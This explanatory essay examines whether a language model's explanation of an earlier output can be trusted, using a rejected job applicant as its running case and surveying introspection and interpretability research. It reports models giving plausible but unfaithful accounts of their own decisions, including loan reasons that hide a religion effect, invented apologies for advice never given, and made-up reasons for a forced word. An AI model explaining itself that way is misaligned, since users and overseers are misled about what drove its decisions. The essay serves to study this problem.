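# Whether a model's explanation of its earlier output can be trusted when no record of that output's production exists

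## What happens when a model is asked why it gave an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text, for example by answering a question or assessing a job application. People often follow up by asking "why did you say that?", and the model usually replies fluently in the first person. A self-explanation is a model's own statement, in words, of why it produced an output. If the model writes it after the output, it is also a post-hoc explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the everyday language of these replies gives a strong impression of transparency, which makes them attractive in high-stakes work such as medicine. Whether that impression is accurate depends on what goes into the replies, and therefore on how a model produces text.

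### From context to output

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists mostly of weights, a very large collection of numbers set by training. Training first adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token in enormous amounts of text. Developers then train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. When someone uses the finished model, the computer combines the incoming tokens with the weights in a long chain of arithmetic, and the intermediate results are called activations. A prompt changes only the context and the activations, not the weights, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) stress in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*.

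The chain ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example, with the vocabulary reduced to four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all of them. This gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure on the longer text, so a 300-token answer takes 300 draws.

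Whoever runs the model can make the draw more or less random with a setting called temperature, which divides every score before the softmax step. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Always taking the most likely token would in principle remove the randomness, but the resulting text tends to be generic and repetitive. Developers therefore mostly sample, so two runs on the same input can produce different text.

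A model can make a hiring decision in a single draw. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of racial and gender bias in résumé screening, instructed each of fourteen models to act as an HR hiring manager and answer with one word, "yes" or "no", on whether a candidate should advance to a phone screen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "no" a probability of 0.7 and "yes" 0.3 for one application. The candidate would then be rejected in about seven draws out of ten. The model produces the "no" by arithmetic over its weights and every token of the input, followed by a draw, without stating a reason at any point. Many current models write out some working, known as reasoning text, before they answer, but they generate the tokens of that text in the same way.

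A model's input usually contains more than the user typed. The context is all the text a model receives when it produces its next words, and much of it may be invisible to the user. Developers normally include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software silently adds before the user's text. Jurafsky and Martin give the length of Claude Opus 4's system prompt as 1,700 words. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also counts tools, external data and the message history as parts of the context. External data often means documents that a search program has retrieved and added to the context. A tool is software, such as a database or a calculator, that the model can call by writing a request, and the result is returned to the model as more text.

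In a hiring tool, the context might therefore hold the employer's instructions, the job advertisement, a list of preferred qualifications, and the text a file converter extracted from the applicant's CV. If the converter lost the second page of a two-page CV, the model assessed only the first page. Any of this can shift the probabilities, and the applicant sees none of it.

### The question "why?" starts a new run

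When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the software adds the question to the end of the available text, and the model generates a continuation token by token, as before. It does not look up the earlier computation. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) therefore argues that producing the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model". A true account of the mechanism would have to draw on what was involved in producing the answer, such as the weights, the activations or the training data. If the model cannot access these when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them, accurately or otherwise. Sarkar adds that asking for the answer and the reason in one prompt does not solve this problem. The request for a reason may well change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the explanation is still the same kind of text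 as the rest of the output.

The way developers connect to these models makes it easy to see that the two runs are separate. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's standard interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program resends the whole conversation with each new turn. A developer can write the earlier turns attributed to Claude, and a model asked to explain such a turn would be accounting for words it never generated. Anthropic is also testing an option that keeps the conversation on Anthropic's computers, but a stored thread expires five minutes after the last request, and the company deletes it within an hour of its last use.

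A model can also explain an earlier output that never existed. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a blogger's collection of such replies, includes one about a startup that had supposedly hired a giraffe as chief executive on ChatGPT's advice. The chat was new and had no history, but ChatGPT apologized and said it had put too much weight on charisma and a commanding physical presence. When told, also falsely, that it had recommended planting radishes too late in the season, ChatGPT explained that it had given generic after-the-last-frost timing better suited to tomatoes or beans. This reply is more troubling because a gardener who had really received bad advice would have found nothing odd in it. These few anecdotes show that a model can give a specific, sensible-sounding reason for a decision it never made, but not how often this happens.

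Sarkar's argument does not fully support the conclusion that language models cannot explain themselves. If the earlier exchange is still in the context, the new run processes the same words again and may have access to some trace of what shaped the first answer, even if the system has discarded the reasoning text between turns. Experiments are needed to determine whether models use such traces. An explanation can also be correct without privileged access, just as an outsider can correctly guess a colleague's motives. Neither objection undermines the more modest claim that the explanation comes from a second run and is not necessarily true just because the same product wrote both texts.

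### Right, convincing, or true to the cause

Someone who asks a model "why?" may want to know whether the answer was right, whether there is a convincing case for it, or what produced it. The same reply often has to answer all three questions, and it can answer one well but fail to answer the others.

Whether an answer is correct depends on whether it matches the facts. Sarkar recounts how New York lawyers filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. The reply was that it was, and that legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis carried it. This reply was only more output from the source in doubt, whereas a search of those databases would have settled the question.

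The field has settled names for the other two properties, plausibility and faithfulness, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) did much to distinguish them. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) states explicitly that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Faithfulness does not depend on correctness either. A tool that rejects a strong candidate because it misread a date, and then gives the misread date as its reason, has given a wrong answer and a faithful explanation.

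A loan experiment provides an example of explanations that were plausible but not faithful. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had models act as loan officers and compared their decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one respect. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. Both times, its written reasons discussed the debt-to-income ratio, which was identical in the two applications. It treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Each explanation looks like ordinary lending judgement when read alone, and neither mentions religion.

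One flipped pair would not prove much, because the researchers sampled only one response to each version and a close decision can flip by chance. But across all 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference far too consistent to be due to chance. Among the pairs where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of responses cited religion as a reason.

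Explanations that are faithful but implausible are harder to find in practice, since few systems offer absurd reasons. OnLabor's *What's the deal with algorithmic discrimination* describes an older résumé-screening tool that found the two best predictors of an employee's success were being named Jared and having played lacrosse. If the tool had given a rejected candidate the explanation "your name is not Jared and you did not play lacrosse", it could have been perfectly faithful, but most readers would have taken it for a malfunction.

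Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. A recruiter who finds a stated reason convincing has judged only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction.

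Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves out nearly all of the model's arithmetic. Researchers cannot directly observe a "reasoning process" to compare the explanation with, so they use indirect tests. According to the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. A coarse standard is enough for many practical disputes. For example, a rejected applicant wants to know which facts in the file made the difference and has no use for a list of activations.

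### A rejected applicant

Suppose a company screens job applications in March with a hiring tool built on a supplier's language model. The tool assembles a prompt for each applicant. For one applicant the model outputs "no", and the company sends a rejection. In September the applicant asks why. Nobody has kept the prompt, and the supplier has changed the model since March. A recruiter asks the current system, which outputs "too little experience". The applicant suspects the cause was a gap in their employment.

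The suspicion is reasonable, though nothing yet confirms it. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of how models respond to paired statements about workplace topics, notes that earlier research has documented hiring stigma against people with employment gaps, and cites wage penalties of up to 31% for mothers returning to work. All ten models in the study, however, tended to agree that a candidate with a gap performs as well as one without, though some did so only weakly. The hiring tool could still be biased. A model can agree with that general statement and still count a gap against a particular CV under a particular employer's instructions, much as the loan model could discuss debt ratios while religion affected its decisions.

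To find out what happened in March, an investigator would first need to know the model version, the configuration and the input. The model version is the exact set of trained weights that produced the output. A product name does not identify it, because a supplier can put new weights behind an old name. The reply in September may well begin "I rejected the application because", but the weights generating that sentence never processed the application in March. The configuration is everything besides the weights and the input that affects the output, including temperature and other sampling settings, tools, filters, and the software that serves the model. The input includes the hidden instructions and the CV as it reached the model.

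A log of the inputs, model version, configuration and output is an independent record if software other than the model writes it when the output is produced. The company in this case has no such log. It has only the fact of the rejection and a three-word reason that a different model produced six months later.

Those three words may fairly describe the CV, satisfy the recruiter and perhaps a manager or a court, and even name the real cause. But the applicant is asking a narrower question, whether a shortage of experience or the gap in employment tipped the output to "no" in March, and it is hard to say how much, if anything, the September reply proves about that.

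## What a model can still read of its earlier processing

The September reply in the hiring case came from a different model that had none of the March input in its context. Most people who ask a model "why?", by contrast, ask a few seconds after the answer, in the same conversation, and usually the same model replies. The information available to that model depends on what its context still holds and on whether its weights are the ones that produced the answer. In the best case, nothing has changed. In other cases, the conversation continues but the software has dropped the reasoning text, someone has pasted an old answer into a new conversation, the model has changed, or the input is lost.

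### The same model in an unbroken conversation

A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and every token passes through all of them. At most layers, an operation called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a paper on what stored model states can reveal, describes each attention layer as computing two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. For a later token, the layer computes a third list, a query, and uses it to weight the stored values according to their keys. In the standard design, the model multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one.

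The software keeps the keys and values of all the tokens so far in a key-value cache, which is separate from the model's weights. Without the cache, the computer would have to process the whole text again for each new token. When a user asks "why did you say that?", the tokens of the question can therefore attend to keys and values that the model computed while reading the CV and writing the "no".

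Servers do not keep these caches for long, and with a stateless interface the developer's program sends only text. But a server can recover the same keys and values by running the same weights on the same text. Attention in these models looks only backwards, so a later token cannot alter the keys and values of an earlier one. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how such models generate text, calls this property causal prefix invariance and derives from it that the cache is an exact summary of the past. The cache therefore contains nothing beyond what the text and the weights determine.

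Strictly, it gets nearly the same numbers. Computers store only a limited number of digits for each, so the order of an addition can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by an AI company, gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size varies with the load, and the order of the additions changes with the batch size.

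Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size affects activations in three small open models. In bfloat16, a compact number format, changing the batch size moved the activations at the end of the prompt by about 1% in the two larger models and about 0.5% in the smallest. In the more precise float32 format, at least 99.9% of the larger models' activation vectors at that point were bit-for-bit identical. The bfloat16 shifts changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token 25% of the paired runs were on different tokens, even though the software always chose the most likely token. A model explaining an existing answer does not generate that answer again, so these small differences cannot change the answer's wording.

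The cache can also hold more than a copy of the words. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (June 2026) examined what happens when one field in a prompt changes after the model has read it. It reports that replacing only the field's own keys and values in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had essentially no effect on the model's decision. The result was −0.028 on a scale where 1 means the decision fully follows the new value. Recomputing the entries for all the tokens after the field gave 1.0. The model had evidently worked out what the field implied as it read on, and its conclusion was stored in the entries for the later words. In a hiring prompt, something like an early verdict on the candidate's experience might be spread over the lines that follow the employment dates, and a post-hoc explanation could in principle draw on it.

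The cache has no entries for text the model could have written but didn't. In the invented hiring decision, "no" has a probability of 0.7 and "yes" has 0.3. The software draws "no" and adds it to the text, and the model computes keys and values for it in the next step. It computes none for "yes", and nothing records the draw itself. The entries for the tokens before the answer may still contain signs that "yes" was possible, since the same computation produced the probabilities. But the model never generated the sentences that would have followed "yes". If it later writes that it considered advancing the candidate and decided against it, it is not recalling a discarded draft, unless it wrote one in its reasoning text.

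### After the software has dropped the reasoning text

Reasoning text is the only place where a model may have written out an alternative and rejected it. The model can reread this text like any other as long as it stays in the context. The provider's rules and the developer's program determine whether it stays.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, as of June 2026, each turn's input and output tokens carry over to the next, while the reasoning tokens are discarded. The main exception is when a model calls tools in the middle of a task. OpenAI then recommends that the program pass back all the reasoning items since the user's last message, so that the model can continue where it left off. Outsiders never see the raw reasoning, though developers can request a summary. In one of the guide's examples, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so only the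 other 162 would carry over to the next turn.

Losing the reasoning text also changes what the model can recompute. When the model first wrote the answer, the answer's tokens attended to the reasoning before them. Without that reasoning, the model computes different keys and values for the same tokens. If a user then asks "why?", the model sees an exchange in which the answer directly follows the request. It can construct sensible reasoning that connects the two, but it cannot check whether the discarded text contained the same steps.

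Newer Claude models can keep more of their earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, documentation that was current in early December 2026, Claude can build on reasoning from earlier turns if the developer's program sends it back, in units called thinking blocks. On models with this feature, a block works only if everything before it is unchanged, including the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message. Otherwise, depending on a setting, the request returns an error or Anthropic's software drops the block. Not all models can read each other's blocks. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cannot read those of Claude Fable 5.1. For several of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a block works only in the account that produced it or a linked one.

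If a block does not suit the current model or account, the software drops it without an error and Claude answers without that reasoning. The reply to the developer's program lists the dropped blocks, but someone using the finished product is unlikely to see the list. Anthropic notes that a router, or a fallback after a refusal, can switch models mid-conversation, so nobody has to request the change. A conversation that looks continuous to the user may therefore have lost its reasoning text, or moved to a different model, between an answer and the question about it.

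Under one of the rules, a developer who removes personal data from a conversation's history must also remove every thinking block after the first place where the data appeared. An employer that deletes an applicant's details from a hiring tool's stored conversation, perhaps for good privacy reasons, would also delete the reasoning that followed them.

### An old answer in a new conversation

Suppose the applicant pastes the rejection into a new chat with the same model and asks why it wrote that. The context now contains the rejection and the question, but not the employer's instructions, the job advertisement or the CV. The weights are the same, but different text precedes the rejection, so the activations differ from the earlier ones.

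A model's text can keep some trace of its authorship even when it is moved out of the model's own turn. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct its own answers to 20 prompts and four other models' answers to the same prompts. They measured the entropy of its next-token predictions, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Entropy was lowest on the model's own answers, even when the researchers presented the answers as the user's text or without conversational formatting. The gap was largest when the answers appeared in the model's own turn. The version of the model without dialogue training showed no such gap.

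A model may thus process its own old answer differently from another writer's, much as people can recognise their own handwriting on a note without remembering why they wrote it. Having the same weights may also help the model predict how it would tend to decide such a case, which does not require access to the earlier run.

A model can recover more of its earlier processing if someone pastes in the complete original input, including the hidden instructions, in the original order and format. The model then recomputes nearly the same states as before. An applicant cannot do this because applicants never see most of that input.

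### A different model or a lost input

If the supplier has replaced the model but the company kept the prompt, the new model can read everything that the old one read, but it computes its own activations from that text with different weights. Even if someone had saved the old model's keys and values, the new model could not use them, because they work only with the weights that produced them. The new model's explanation may identify the real cause of the output, but it is an inference from the text rather than a report of how the old model produced it.

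A company might instead have the old weights but not the prompt. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so they contain no trace of the application it processed in March. Without the prompt, the company can't recompute the activations. An approximate reconstruction, such as one based on the applicant's own copy of the CV, could differ from the original in ways that affected the output, for instance if the file converter had lost a page.

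### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

In the best of these cases, the model can still read much of its earlier processing. This bears on Sarkar's argument that language models cannot explain themselves, which relies on the claim that the model has no access to what produced the output. He proposes calling models' explanations "exoplanations" because, in his view, they are outside the output they describe and give no more insight into the process behind it than the output itself does.

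The usual reply is that the cache provides the missing access. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a version of this argument and credits it to a writer known as Janus. Information in these models moves up through the layers at each token and across from earlier tokens to later ones through the cached keys and values. If each step goes either up one layer or on to the next token, a route that climbs *m* layers and crosses *n* tokens can take its steps in (*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! *n*!) different orders. This gives 6 routes for two layers and two tokens, and 184,756 for ten of each. Janus concludes that the architecture does allow models, in principle, to introspect on earlier internal states.

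This is a good reply about activations, but Sarkar's list of what a true explanation might have to draw on also includes the training data and the weights. The weights do the computing, but the cache gives the model no way to inspect and describe them or the documents it learned from. If a model rejects applicants with career gaps because of something in its training, the cache may show the effect but not what in the training caused it.

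The number of connections also doesn't show how much information the model uses from them. A model could have all these connections and still compose its reasons entirely from the visible words. To find out, researchers have to change an earlier internal state, keep the text the same, and see whether the model's later explanation changes.

### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. The method, concept injection, starts by recording a model's activations when someone asks it to talk about a word such as "bread". Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a pattern that roughly represents bread. The researcher then adds this pattern to the activations at a chosen layer while the model processes something unrelated.

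In the experiment that comes closest to a request for an explanation, the model read a sentence and was asked to reply with the first word that came to mind. Lindsey's software filled in a random word as the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. The user then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

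Lindsey then added the matching concept to the activations for the sentence, at a point before the forced word, without changing the text. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as its own choice and made up a reason for having thought of it. In one of two printed examples, the reason was so odd that the model backed away from it, but in the other it was plausible and the model stated it confidently.

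Lindsey ran this experiment on 50 random pairs of a sentence and a forced word and counted how often the model disowned the word. Planting the matching concept before the forced word lowered that rate, most strongly at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. As a control, Lindsey planted a random other concept to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the planted pattern had not simply overwritten what the model had read. Planting the concept only afterwards, on the words of the question "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", had no similar effect, which indicates that the result depended on the model's state before the forced word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many of the other models showed it to some degree.

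Sarkar's condition therefore does not hold in general. Whether the model claimed the word as its own depended on an earlier internal state that was not in the text. But the experiment illustrates confabulation at least as well. The word came from Lindsey's software, so no explanation of why the model had picked it could have been true. Access to the earlier state led the model to say it had meant the word, and it made up reasons to fit.

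The result doesn't establish what information the model used. Lindsey notes that it might look up a stored intention, estimate afresh how likely the word was from its representation of the sentence, or do something in between. Asvin G. and Lindsey studied the mechanism more directly in Llama-3.1-70B by swapping parts of the cache. They wrote eight pairs of prompts of matched length, each pairing an open prompt, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with a specific one, such as the same request about haggis. The model had to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. At some point before the report, the researchers replaced the keys and values for the user's words with those from the paired prompt.

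Swapping the cache changed the model's report in both directions. When the model had answered the open prompt freely, it correctly reported no prefill. After the researchers swapped in the cache from the specific prompt, it falsely reported a prefill in all eight subject areas for at least one timing of the swap. The researchers ran the opposite test in the five areas where the model reliably detected a short prefill. Before the swap, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. With the matching cache, that probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

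The swap worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before it assessed itself. So the model compared the answer with the stored states when it needed to report, rather than recalling a judgment it had made while writing. This is direct evidence that a model can read the cache when it reports on an earlier output.

The swap result is weaker evidence that the model read its own intention, which is how Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret it. The swap replaces everything the cache holds about the user's words, including what the user asked for. If the cache represents a request for haggis, an answer about pizza looks out of place and an answer about haggis now fits, whether or not the model ever had a plan. A model that only checked answers against requests would behave much the same way.

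### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

Reporting why it made a decision requires much more of a model than reporting whether a word was expected. A second group of experiments tests how much detail a model can report. The researchers tell the model that they may plant a "thought" in its activations, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.

Lindsey found that, at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without one. When the set-up was not explained and the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had picked up the planted concept. A recruiter who asks "why did you reject this candidate?" gives the model even less of a hint about which internal state to look for.

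Some apparent successes at detecting planted concepts come from a bias towards answering "yes". In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) at first got up to 97.3% accuracy from Llama-3.1-8B when they asked whether a concept had been planted. They then planted the same concepts and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The concepts pushed the model towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount, which showed that they had made it more inclined to agree and that it wasn't detecting them. Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no such bias, so the problem may be specific to smaller models.

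In another task with the same small model, Hahami and colleagues planted a concept in one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was. A general bias towards answering "yes" would not help it choose. The model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had the concept planted more strongly up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Both abilities appeared only when the researchers intervened in the early layers. So the later computation had access to the location of the disturbance, even though the model's plain "yes" had been worthless as evidence.

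A model that can tell where something happened in its processing may still be unable to tell what it was. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test on two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported a planted thought in 53.9% of its usable replies, and neither model reported one when nothing had been planted. But Qwen3-235B named the right concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. Its wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had planted. Of 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

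Wrong guesses also came earlier in the reply, after about 12 words, while right ones could take as many as 43. Lederman and Mahowald then stopped the intervention at the end of the prompt, so that the model wrote its reply undisturbed. The model reported a planted thought about as often as before, but it mentioned the correct concept much less often when the intervention had been applied at the middle and later layers. Many of the correct answers had apparently come from the intervention continuing to push the model towards the word, rather than from the model reading its earlier state. The weaker result is the relevant one for post-hoc explanations, because a model giving one has only its earlier state to go on.

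The detection is not very specific either. At one setting where it worked well, Qwen also agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which they planted nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the simpler test, often classed this as a planted thought. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly replied that nothing had happened.

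The models could not reliably distinguish an instruction in plain view from interference with their activations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be reacting to anything irregular. They leave open the possibility that models can introspect, and note that training could probably teach them the distinction. This failure matters to someone who wants an explanation, such as the applicant, who needs to know which influence affected the decision.

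Whether the model reports any of this depends heavily on how someone asks. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues planted a concept in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, only while it was building the cache for the first turn. They fixed the wording of that turn in advance and removed the concept before asking about it, so any effect had to come through the cache. When they asked without any added text, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% with the concept planted and 0.2% without it. When they added a text with Janus's account of the cache and the summary of Lindsey's paper, the probability rose to 39.9% with the concept planted and only to 0.8% without it.

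The information was already present in the model's intermediate layers. When the researchers applied the model's final scoring step to those layers, "yes" scored close to 100% on trials with a planted concept, before the last few layers suppressed it. With another prompt, they could also sometimes read from the layers near the end which of nine concepts had been planted. This worked 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the planted concept persists, not that the model recognises it as something that happened to it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point.

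No single way of asking works for every model. Of 24 combinations tried on the Qwen model, the most accurate paired a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient with meaningless filler text. Its accuracy was 84%, where guessing gives 50%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the text about introspection that had helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A model may therefore carry the information and still answer "no", so its denial that some factor affected it is poor evidence that the factor had no effect.

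*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes models with a planted state that represented pain and changed their behavior. Researchers could still read the state from the activations at the point where the answer formed, and could train a model to name it without error. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports of pain than in matched control runs, except in one case, where the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

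Conversely, models can name a concept without having detected anything. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), two Mamba models, which carry a running summary of the text forward, were given the start of a reply that said they had detected a thought and stopped just before naming it. One completed the reply with the planted word in 49 of 101 cases and the other in 93 of 99. As the paper acknowledges, the researchers had supplied the claim of detection, so this does not show that either model would have noticed the planted word unprompted. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, reviews the wider research on whether models have privileged access to their inner states and calls the results mixed.

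### What the access covers

With the original context and the same weights, a model can sometimes report that a word did not fit its earlier processing, that something irregular happened, or roughly where it happened. Occasionally it can name a concept that was active at the time. The experiments showing this planted single concepts, mostly strong ones, and the models' reports were often wrong. None of the experiments planted a reason for a decision, such as a penalty for an employment gap, and tested whether the model could later identify it among the other reasons in the file. To do that, the model would have to know which of many active considerations decided the outcome, which is harder than noticing that "bread" was out of place.

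So even if the recruiter had asked in March, straight after the "no", the reply would have deserved only modest trust. The model could have reread the employer's instructions and the CV as the converter delivered it, and its account might have drawn on conclusions still in the cache. A reason such as "too little experience" could have been connected to the computation behind the rejection, but nobody could have told from the wording whether it was. By September the prompt was gone and the supplier had changed the model. The new model could not have read the old model's states when it wrote about the rejection, because the cache was gone and there was no text from which to recompute it.

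## How a convincing explanation can arise without knowledge of the cause

The recruiter who asked in September about the March rejection still got a sensible answer because the new model had other material to work with. It had learned from its training text how people usually explain rejections, and the question indicated that a rejection had happened. If the recruiter also pasted in the CV, the model could look there for a weak point. A model can compose a plausible reason from this material, and the reason may even be right, but the material would be the same whatever had caused the rejection.

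### Learning to explain and learning to do

Training text contains many explanations that people wrote for one another, in rejection letters, worked exam answers and apologies. A model that learns to predict this text learns which reasons usually go with which outcomes. It also learns the writers' habit of leaving some reasons out. An employer who turns someone down because of an employment gap will rarely put that in the letter, so the model is probably more likely to produce "too little experience" than "employment gap", whatever the real cause.

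The same training makes the model good at tasks, but nothing forces the method it uses to match the method it describes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found such a mismatch when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, added two-digit numbers. They built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million "features", patterns that often stand for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features had contributed to an answer.

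For 36 + 59, the tracing showed two routes running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which led to "the sum is near 92". The other route dealt only with the last digits. The model recognised a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and looked up, as if in a memorised table, that their sum ends in 5. It answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

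The researchers then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" The model described the method children learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When the researchers traced the 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. The reply was partly right, since the model had combined the 6 with the 9. But as far as the tracing shows, the 9 in 95 came from the rough estimate, which the reply left out, not from a carried 1.

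Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding developed separately as training adjusted its weights. That is plausible, but they traced how the model produced its answer, not how it produced its explanation, so the study doesn't directly show where the explanation came from.

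The researchers estimate that the tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of the mechanism. But they did confirm that the last-digit route affects outputs. In a journal citation where the model had to predict the year 1995, they replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, and the prediction changed to 1998.

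It is harder to show that the model never carried the 1. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) objects that nobody has found an addition circuit in which changing a digit also updates the carry correctly. The circuits found so far may therefore be incidental to how models add. If Claude 3.5 Haiku did carry the 1 in a way the tracing could not detect, its explanation was more faithful than it appeared.

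Newer work on other models still points to parallel routes. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for all kinds of addition, including with months and hours. The neurons represent numbers on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 5, 15 and 95 fall on the same spot, much as 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. do on a clock. The result on any one circle therefore fits more than one possible sum, but the results together identify the right one.

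A model can run several processes at once, but a written explanation has to present them one after another. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of finding the square root of 144, where a model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 is 144, apply a procedure for roots and match the problem to similar ones. Even a model with good access to its own processing would have to simplify this heavily to put it in a sentence.

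*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the method a model writes out differs from the one it uses in two-digit multiplication. The prompt told three small models to write out long multiplication before answering, so the text was reasoning and not a post-hoc explanation. For 34 × 27, a model would write the partial products 238 and 680, then their sum, 918. The researchers changed one partial product by up to 9. If 238 becomes 243, a model that adds its partial products should write 923, while one that has recalled the answer will still write 918. The researchers used the results to train a detector on the model's activations.

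In 23.6% of Qwen3-8B's cases and 15.8% of Gemma2-9B's, the written partial products added up, but the detector indicated that the model had recalled the answer. The written and detected methods agreed in more than half of each model's cases. So a textbook method in the reply may be the method the model used, or it may be there because the prompt or the training text called for it.

### Reasons that fit the visible answer

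When someone asks about an earlier answer, that answer is usually in the context, and the model can work backwards from it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested how strongly two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, depend on having that answer. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point every run contained the same text, so the model was in the same internal state each time and could not have chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. Yet when the user later asked which option it had chosen, its answers across runs were spread over all ten.

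When the prompt instead told the model that its secret choice was number 8, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Shkolnikov also let the random draw pick an option and left the result in the conversation. The models' later answers matched that option in about 99% of cases, and their explanations justified it. If the prompt supplied a reason along with the choice, the models repeated that reason, and otherwise they produced one that fitted the choice.

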